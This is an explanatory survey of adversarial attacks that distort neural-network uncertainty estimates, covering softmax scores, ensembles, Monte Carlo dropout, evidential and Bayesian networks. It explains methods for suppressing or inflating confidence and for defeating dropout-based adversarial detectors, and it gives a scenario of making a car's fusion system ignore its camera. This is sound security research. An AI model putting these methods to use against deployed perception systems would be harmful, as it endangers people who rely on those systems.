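# Whether ensemble, dropout, evidential and softmax uncertainty estimates survive adversarial perturbation

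## How networks estimate uncertainty and how an attacker can distort it

An uncertainty estimate is a number that a neural network computes alongside a prediction to indicate how likely the prediction is to be wrong. A machine with several sensors can use these estimates to decide which sensor to follow. Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a separate network classifies the data from each. If the camera network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the lidar network gives "clear road" a probability of 0.6, software that follows the more confident network will brake the car. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar use, in which a car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector is unsure.

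The arrangement also lets an attacker target the network's confidence. Someone who can slightly alter the camera image only needs to lower the 0.9 to 0.55, rather than change "pedestrian" to "clear road" as in the usual attack on an image classifier. The car then follows the lidar and does not brake. The camera network still gives the right answer, so checking its accuracy does not reveal the attack. When the camera network makes a mistake on its own, raising its confidence does similar damage, because the mistake then overrides a correct lidar reading.

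Most experiments on such attacks cover four ways of estimating uncertainty: the softmax score of a single network, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks.

### The softmax score and temperature scaling

A classification network ends in one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

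The softmax score is the largest of these probabilities, which belongs to the predicted class. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the score is 0.84.

Whether 0.84 means anything depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. In a well-calibrated network, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Guo and colleagues measured departures from this by sorting $n$ predictions into bins according to their score, taking the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin $b$, and averaging the gaps in proportion to the number $n_b$ of predictions in the bin. The result is the expected calibration error:

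$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b) \rvert$$

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an error of 16.53%, with scores well above its accuracy. Temperature scaling cut this to 1.26%. The method divides every logit by one number $T$, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

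With $T = 2$, the score of 0.84 in the example above falls to 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Guo and colleagues assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data, but an attacker's image does not. They also use the same $T$ for every input. If a perturbation moves the logits of one image from (3, 1, 0) to (9, 1, 0), a temperature of 2 still gives a top score of 0.97.

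The softmax score can mislead even without an attacker. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) pointed out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often misread the softmax output as the model's confidence. A single network is a single function, and far from the training data the softmax can turn its extrapolated logits into a probability close to 1, even though many other functions that fit the training data equally well would give a different answer there. Ensembles and dropout both address this by using more than one function.

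### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed to train $M$ networks from different random starting weights, each on the whole training set in a different random order, and to average their probabilities:

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{mk}$$

The default ensemble has five networks. An optional step also trains each network on copies of the images perturbed by 1% of the input range.

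Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions for the same input from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time, run the input through the network several times, and take the mean and variance of the outputs. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over plausible models instead of a single one. The method works on any network trained with dropout and needs no further training, though all the passes share one set of weights.

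On clean but unfamiliar data, an ensemble seems to estimate uncertainty better than dropout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained both on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. The ensemble's uncertainty on the letters rose much faster as they added members than dropout's did as they added passes, and dropout remained highly confident on some letters. However, this comparison included no adversarial inputs, and the ranking may not hold for inputs optimised against these estimates.

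### Entropy, variance and mutual information

Several numbers can summarise a set of $M$ members or passes, and they respond to different things. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared three. Predictive entropy is the spread of the averaged probabilities:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$$

Predictive variance is how far the members' probabilities lie from their average, itself averaged over the classes:

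$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{mk} - \bar{p}_k)^2$$

Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the members' entropies:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Three members and two classes are enough to show the difference. The entropies below use natural logarithms.

| Members' probabilities for class A | Mean | Predictive entropy | Predictive variance | Mutual information |
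|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Members that disagree but average 0.6 have the same entropy in their mean prediction as members that all give 0.6. Only variance and mutual information distinguish the two cases. Unanimous 0.6s suggest an ambiguous input, such as a digit halfway between 1 and 7, on which more training data would not help (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer (epistemic uncertainty).

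Variance and mutual information tend to rise and fall together. Smith and Gal showed that the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each ensemble member from the average, which equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of members, $M$.

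The table shows what an attacker must change to hide each kind of uncertainty. Making the members agree on any probability, such as 0.6, removes the variance. Removing the entropy requires pushing the average probability towards 0 or 1, which also removes the mutual information because, as Smith and Gal noted, mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. A system that uses only the variance is therefore easier to attack, at least in theory, than one that also uses the entropy.

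### Evidential networks

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, wanted an estimate of ignorance from a single pass. They replaced the softmax layer with one that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class. Adding one to each gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Two quantities follow:

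$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Sensoy and colleagues call $S$ the Dirichlet strength. It is the total evidence for all classes plus the constant $K$. The vacuity, $u$, is the evidential measure of lack of knowledge. The expected probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$. With no evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is 1, $S$ equals $K$ and the vacuity is 1.

With three classes, parameters of (2, 1, 1) give $S = 4$, a vacuity of 0.75 and a probability of 0.5 for the leading class. Parameters of (31, 1, 1) give $S = 33$, a vacuity of 0.09 and a probability of 0.94. Parameters of (11, 11, 11) also give $S = 33$ and a vacuity of 0.09, but the evidence is evenly split, so each class has a probability of one third. Low vacuity means there is plenty of evidence, whether or not it favors one class, so a reader also needs the expected probabilities.

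The network learns how much evidence to output from its loss function. For a training example with correct label $y$ (1 for the right class, 0 elsewhere) and expected probabilities $\hat{p}_k$, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_k (y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}$$

The second term shrinks as $S$ grows, which rewards evidence, and a separate penalty pushes evidence for wrong classes back towards zero. These terms apply only during training. The network does not compare a new input with the training data. It computes $S$ with the same layers that predict the class, so an attacker can compute how each pixel affects $S$ just as they can for the predicted class.

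### Gradient attacks

Attackers work within a perturbation budget, the largest change they may make to an input under a stated norm. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the $L_2$ norm, it caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The simplest attack that uses gradients is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the network's loss $L$ on an input $x$ with label $y$, works backwards through the network with weights $\theta$ to find whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

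$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$ to explain why such small changes work. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of the range, the output moves by about $96m$, as much as if 96 inputs with average weights had each moved across their full range. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the small changes to add up in a similar way. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

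Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and, after each, returns the image to the nearest point that the budget allows, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Their evidence concerns the classification loss, but an attack on an uncertainty estimate optimises a different function, and the choice of function affects how well the attack works. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, got better results by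 minimising the logarithm of the predictive variance than by minimising the variance itself. An estimate that withstands one PGD attack may therefore fail against another with a better objective.

### Access to the network and random gradients

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker does not, and has two main options. The attacker can query the network and watch how its outputs change, or train a substitute network on similar data, attack the substitute and hope that the same perturbation fools the original. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on attacked images to harden them. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

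Different networks often misclassify the same perturbed image, so an attack built on one can transfer to another. This matters for ensembles because their members differ only in their random starts and the order of the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that averaging several models does not significantly reduce vulnerability to label attacks, which are perturbations chosen to change the predicted class. If one perturbation moves all the members' predictions the same way, the ensemble has no disagreement to measure.

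Dropout poses a different difficulty for the attacker. Each pass switches off different units, so each pass gives a different gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists such stochastic gradients among the ways in which a defence can seem robust merely because the attacker's gradients are poor. The standard answer is expectation over transformation, which *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes as sampling the gradient repeatedly and averaging:

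$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the network with the $i$-th random choice of units switched off. If three passes give gradients of +3, −1 and +4 for a pixel value, an attacker who used only the second would move the value the wrong way, but the average, +2, has the right sign. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) used a related method against dropout uncertainty, sampling a set of networks with fixed dropout choices and attacking them together. To change the predictive variance, which is defined only across passes, the attacker computes it over a batch of passes and takes its gradient.

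The averaging requires more computation and little else. Ledda and colleagues used 150 steps with 30 passes per step against dropout, or 4,500 passes per image. The same 150 steps would need 750 passes against an ensemble of five and 150 against a single softmax or evidential network. Even 4,500 passes through a small image classifier is a modest amount of computation.

### Comparing budgets

Experiments state their perturbation budgets in different norms, so the numbers are not interchangeable. An $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets an attacker change each of $n$ pixel values by up to $\varepsilon$, which gives a change with an $L_2$ length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

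| Image | Pixel values | Largest $L_2$ change at $L_\infty = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.88 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 12.2 |

On a 32×32 colour image, an $L_2$ budget of 1.74 permits every perturbation that an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 permits, and many others. For example, it lets the attacker turn one pixel from black to white, a change with an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which the $L_\infty$ budget rules out. An estimate that holds at $L_2 = 1.74$ therefore also holds at 8/255, but one that fails at $L_2 = 1.74$ might still hold at 8/255. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the same image, changes each value by about 2.3/255.

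The meaning of a perturbation budget also depends on the scale of the inputs. A budget of 8/255 is defined for pixel values between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues applied $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to CIFAR-10 images after preprocessing that left the values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their 0.1 is not a tenth of the raw pixel range.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

An uncertainty attack is a perturbation chosen to change the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the predicted class changes. Ledda and colleagues write both of its forms as one problem. If $U$ is the uncertainty estimate and $\delta$ the perturbation, the attacker looks for

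$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p < \varepsilon$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives an overconfidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty, and $\gamma = -1$ gives an underconfidence attack, which raises it. Ledda and colleagues describe the overconfidence attack as a threat to a system's integrity, because it does most harm on wrong predictions and on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind the network never trained on. Their example is a crowd-counting tool for the police. If bad weather makes it undercount and an attacker has suppressed the uncertainty, officers may trust the wrong figure. The underconfidence attack threatens availability. For example, a doctor whose software flags every tumour outline as doubtful has to check them all by hand. Ledda and colleagues implemented only the overconfidence attack and left the other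 to future work.

Unlike both of these, a label attack raises the loss on the correct class and succeeds when the predicted class changes, so the attacker needs the correct label or a substitute for it. An overconfidence attack needs neither, because it can push the network further towards whatever class it already predicts, right or wrong. It therefore moves away from the boundary between classes from the first step, whereas a label attack has to cross that boundary, where two classes tie and the softmax score is low. In experiments by Ledda and colleagues, uncertainty under a label attack first rose, then fell once the prediction had flipped. A label attack with a small budget may thus leave the network wrong but visibly uncertain, while one with a large budget can leave it wrong and confident, as with the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed.

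An underconfidence attack on a softmax score starts in much the same direction as a label attack, towards the decision boundary, but can stop before reaching it. In a two-class problem the score is lowest at the boundary, where it is 0.5, so any perturbation that flips the class passes through every confidence level between the starting score and 0.5. Lowering the camera network's confidence should therefore take no larger a perturbation than making it misclassify, and usually a smaller one. An attacker can make an evidential network uncertain without approaching the boundary at all. Moving the parameters from (31, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1) raises the vacuity from 0.09 to 0.75, while the first class remains the prediction.

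### The risk-coverage curve and AURC

No ground truth exists for uncertainty, which makes it awkward to say when an attack has succeeded. Ledda and colleagues define success as breaking the statistical link between high uncertainty and error. One way to look at that link is to accept only the predictions above some confidence threshold and see how accurate they are, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did for ensembles and dropout. The risk-coverage curve is a close relative. Coverage is the share of predictions that a system accepts, starting with the most confident, and risk is the error rate among those. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. For $n$ predictions sorted from most to least confident,

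$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the first } i}{i}$$

Suppose a network makes four predictions and gets one wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the risks as coverage increases are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is 0.52. A random ranking gives 0.25 on average, because a random selection of predictions is expected to contain the same share of errors as the whole set. The expected risk therefore equals the overall error rate at every coverage, so the expected AURC equals it too.

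When an attack does not change accuracy, the resulting AURC can be compared with fixed reference values. For a network with a 5% error rate on a large test set, AURC is about 0.001 for a perfect ranking, 0.05 for a random one, and about 0.20 for the worst possible one, in which every error is ranked above every correct answer. A value above 0.05 means that the confidence ranking is worse than random, and a user would do better to ignore it.

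Confidence values affect AURC only through their order. If an attacker halved every confidence that the camera network outputs, the AURC would not change. The attack would show up only in a measure of calibration, such as the expected calibration error. But a car that compares the camera's confidence with the lidar's would start to follow the lidar.

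## Using dropout and Bayesian uncertainty to detect adversarial images

In 2017 several research groups hoped that uncertainty estimates would detect adversarial images. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, a thin surface called the data manifold. A label attack should push an image off this surface, into a region where the network has seen no training data. Dropout passes ought to disagree there, and a system could reject any image that made them disagree. A fusion system would also automatically reduce the influence of an attacked camera.

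Early results were encouraging. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) tested Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian models that keep a distribution over functions, and found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial images in many of its tests.

### A detector based on dropout variance

The best-known detector of this kind used ordinary dropout networks. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a network $T = 50$ times with dropout on and computed

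$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \cdot p_t \;-\; \bar{p}\cdot\bar{p}$$

where $p_t$ is the vector of class probabilities on pass $t$ and $\bar{p}$ is their average. This is the predictive variance multiplied by the number of classes. If $U$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image. For scale, passes that alternate between 0.9 and 0.7 for one class and give the remainder to a single other class have a $U$ of 0.02.

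Feinman and colleagues added a density estimate, which compares the network's last hidden layer activations on a new image with those on training images of the predicted class. They expected the density estimate to catch adversarial images far from the predicted class, and the dropout variance to catch those near a class boundary. A small classifier combined the two measures.

They tested the variance on images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, and the table gives the share whose variance rose. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and the basic iterative method is closely related to PGD.

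| Label attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Basic iterative method, stopped when the class changes | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Basic iterative method, continued well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The main problem already appears in the third row, where an attacker who knew nothing about the detector kept perturbing CIFAR-10 images after their predicted class had changed. Only 4% of the resulting images had higher variance than the originals. However, the extra steps increased the average $L_2$ length of the perturbation from 0.48 to 2.14.

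The density estimate covered this gap, since it decreased for 98.8% of the same images. Using both measures, Feinman and colleagues reported an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on photographs of house numbers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the combining classifier was trained on examples of the same attacks it had to detect.

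In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reran this detector on MNIST. With a threshold of 0.02, the variance alone caught 96% of images from FGSM and one other weak attack, with fewer than 1% false positives. The detector is sometimes credited with a matching 96% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate, but Feinman and colleagues report no such number.

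### Fooling many dropout passes at once

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including this one, with a stronger attack of their own. Their attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and looks for the closest image $x'$ that the network assigns to it:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The loss $\ell$ falls as the logit of $t$ rises relative to the others and stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ sets how confident the model must be in the wrong answer. The constant $c$ balances keeping the perturbation small against making the attack succeed.

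When the attacker ignored the detector, the variance-based detector caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together. They first treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, with a logit that grew with $U$, and searched for an image that the combined system would assign to $t$. The detector still caught 60% of the images because $U$ depends on the probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single $c$ worked throughout.

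Their next attempt left $U$ out of the objective altogether:

1. Draw $K$ dropout patterns and freeze each one, which gives $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ for each network.
3. Minimise the sum of these losses, together with the size of the perturbation.

An image that fools enough frozen networks will very probably also fool a new random pass. The passes then predict the same wrong class with little variance. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

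The attack did need larger perturbations. On MNIST, their average $L_2$ length rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68, which Carlini and Wagner considered close to visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes stayed invisible. For comparison, an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ length of up to 1.74 on images of that size.

The perturbations also worked without access to the target network. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different parts of the data and built the adversarial images using only one of them. The images fooled the second network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the perturbation's length grew by another 15%, to 4.23. An image that fools a network under many dropout patterns already transfers, in effect, across many different networks.

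Dropout variance was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. The density estimate did worse, rating 80% of their adversarial images on CIFAR-10 as more typical of the predicted class than the original image was of its own. The combined detector therefore can't rely on the density estimate when the variance fails, as it had before.

For sensor fusion, the fivefold increase is less reassuring than it looks, because it applies to attacks that both change the label to a chosen class and hide the disagreement among the passes. An attacker who targets only the spread of the passes has an easier job.

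### Entropy, mutual information and the holes in dropout uncertainty

Smith and Gal thought the choice of uncertainty measure explained much of why some detectors seemed to work and others did not. Predictive entropy tends to be low for adversarial images because a label attack pushes the probability of one class towards 1. It also raises false alarms on harmless but ambiguous images, whereas mutual information should not.

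To test this, they blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gave two superimposed digits, unlike anything in the training set. The second method used an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Decoding a point halfway between two compressed digits gave a plausible but ambiguous digit. Over 3,000 pairs, entropy did not separate the two kinds of blend, but mutual information was clearly higher for the superimposed digits.

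The next experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, a large pretrained network with dropout only before the new final layer, and 20 dropout passes. The non-adversarial images were a mixture of clean photographs and photographs with random noise. Each attack had an $L_\infty$ budget of 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Label attack | AUC, entropy of one network | AUC, entropy with dropout | AUC, mutual information |
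|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUC of 0.07 is much worse than chance and means that the network was nearly always more certain about the adversarial images than about the harmless ones. Only mutual information did better than chance, and only slightly, even though none of these attacks tried to lower it.

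In Smith and Gal's results on this task, the basic iterative method changed the label in 90% of cases with dropout and 76% without it, which is evidence against their conclusion that dropout makes a network harder to attack. They noted that dropout had lowered this model's accuracy, so it may be a poor test.

Smith and Gal's more lasting contribution was to map where dropout uncertainty fails. They compressed each MNIST image to two numbers, decoded points from all over the resulting plane, and coloured each point by the network's uncertainty. The uncertainty looked sensible near the real digits, but further out there were "holes" where the decoded images were nonsense and the network's uncertainty was low. The network classified one of these scribbles as a 2 with high confidence. Their explanation is that all dropout passes are variations on one trained network, so they explore only one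 of the many solutions that fit the data. When the passes make the same mistake far from the data, their agreement results in low uncertainty.

To fix this, they proposed an ensemble of dropout networks with different random initializations, treating every forward pass of every network as one sample. Even a small ensemble filled in some of the holes on the map. They did not attack the ensemble, and warned that it might not match the true distribution over models either.

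The cats-and-dogs result has not held up. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the published code and found three errors:

- The network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics of the current batch, were still in training mode. Smith and Gal evaluated clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so these statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to.
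- The code clipped the noisy images to the range 0 to 1 although their pixel values ran on a scale of 0 to 255. This erased most of the content, and the resulting near-identical images had very low mutual information.
- The attack applied the softmax function to outputs that were already probabilities, which weakened it.

The clipping error alone could account for the apparent success. If half of the harmless images were noisy, and all of these had lower mutual information than any adversarial image, the detector would rank every noisy image correctly. An overall AUC of 0.73 would then correspond to about 0.46 on the clean photographs, slightly worse than guessing. This is only a rough calculation, but it is consistent with the corrected experiment, in which Feng and colleagues found that rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy, whether they used mutual information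 or entropy.

A stronger attack on the same network first fooled it with dropout switched off, then took 40 steps to lower the uncertainty with dropout on. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector failed.

### Wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty

Most of the attacks above aim at the label and affect the uncertainty as a by-product. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty an explicit requirement:

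$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \mathrm{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \mathrm{uncertainty}(x)$$

The model must misclassify the perturbed input with high confidence and be no more uncertain about it than about the original. Such inputs are hard to find directly on a Bayesian neural network because its uncertainty changes erratically from one input to the next. Grosse and colleagues therefore created them on a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty is smooth, and then passed them to the neural network.

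The attack always succeeded on the Gaussian process, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. The uncertainty requirement barely increased the average perturbation for telling 3 from 8, from 0.029 to 0.030, and for telling 1 from 9 it stayed at 0.053. The increase was larger on a spam-filtering task, from 0.006 to 0.008.

The Bayesian neural network normally had low uncertainty when it was right and high uncertainty when it was wrong, even on Carlini–Wagner images built on an ordinary network. The new examples reversed this pattern, producing many confident mistakes and some uncertain correct answers. A fusion rule that relied on the network's confidence would have given its predictions the most weight when they were wrong.

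The experiments were small, with only two-class tasks and a Gaussian process trained on 750 examples. The evidence for transfer is a set of histograms, with no success rate. Still, the experiments show that an attacker can suppress the uncertainty of one kind of Bayesian model with adversarial examples crafted against another kind.

### The argument that Bayesian averaging cancels attack gradients

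Smith and Gal blamed dropout, which is only a crude approximation to Bayesian inference, and expected better inference to improve robustness. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) offered a mathematical reason to expect this.

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of networks drawn from its posterior, the distribution over its weights given the training data. Suppose the corner pixel is black in every training image. Two networks that fit the data equally well may respond differently when that pixel brightens, one losing confidence in the right answer and the other gaining it. If the first has a loss gradient of +3 for the pixel and the second −3, the average is zero and gives an attacker no information about how to change the pixel.

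Carbone and colleagues proved a general version for very large networks with unlimited training data:

1. Each fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. Moving along the manifold does not change the loss, so any gradient must point straight off it.
2. For almost every image and every network with such a gradient, there is another network that makes the same predictions on the manifold and has the opposite gradient.
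3. If the prior does not favour any of these networks, the posterior gives both the same weight.

The expected gradient is therefore zero:

$$\big\langle \nabla_x L(x,w) \big\rangle_{p(w\mid D)} = 0$$

Here $p(w\mid D)$ is the posterior over weights $w$ given the data $D$. FGSM moves each pixel by the sign of this quantity and so leaves the image unchanged.

The theorem applies only to the true posterior, so it does not cover dropout or deep ensembles. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that no real network reaches the limit of unlimited data and that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a given network comes to it. The theorem is also limited to gradients at points on the manifold. An adversarial image can exist nearby even when the gradient at the starting image is zero, and an attacker can start the search from a different point.

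They tested the idea on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow simulation method that researchers regard as the gold standard, and with variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler fitted distribution. The attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and averaged gradients over 250 sampled networks. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 500 images. In the "random noise" column, each pixel moved up or down at random by the full budget.

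| Data and inference method | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished, but a broken attack could also produce this result. The noisy image is within the attacker's perturbation limit, so a competent search should find an image at least as harmful.

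### Retesting the claim

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these results and behind *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a later paper that repeated the claim. They found three faults in the attacks but did not dispute the theorem.

The double softmax appeared here too. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into at most 0.09, so the attacker sees only a small difference between a right answer and a wrong one. The networks also had such large logits that the computation overflowed and returned gradients of exactly zero for many images.

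The third fault is subtler, because it concerns what to average. The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses. Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions first and then taking the gradient of the loss of that average:

$$g = \nabla_x L\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x,\theta_i),\; y\Big)$$

In an example with two sampled networks and two classes, one network still gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the other, already fooled, gives it 0.001. Averaging the gradients of the losses puts about ten times as much weight on the logits of the fooled network as on those of the other, although fooling it further gains nothing. The recommended formula instead puts about ninety times as much weight on the network that is still right.

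With these repairs, accuracy on MNIST under a 40-step PGD attack was 2.2% for the HMC network and 0.07% for the variational one, compared with the originally reported 97.0% and 93.8%. The comparison is not quite fair because the retest used a budget of 0.3, three times the original, but the faults also matter at equal budgets. Feng and colleagues found the same double softmax and averaging of gradients in the code of a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues on certified robustness. For an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the faulty attack left an accuracy of 40%, while a correct one would leave about 6%.

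They also retested a regularisation method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make Bayesian networks robust. The original PGD attack used the gradient of a single randomly drawn network and a step size more than ten thousand times the perturbation budget, so each step moved the image to the edge of the permitted region. Under the corrected attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.16 fell from 11.4% to 4.2%.

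Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four inference methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, and two forms of variational inference, one over the network's weights and a newer one over the functions the network computes. The table gives accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Perturbations are limited to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and every method exceeds 92% accuracy on unperturbed images.

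| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | not feasible |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational, over weights | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Variational, over functions | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Single ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

No Bayesian method did noticeably better than the ordinary network, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller budgets either. The Fashion-MNIST column uses the same budget as Carbone and colleagues' experiment, in which the HMC network kept 82.6%. The networks differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between the two results.

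The detection test mixed clean and adversarial images in equal numbers, rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If the network gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that always rejects the clean images first scores 12.5%.

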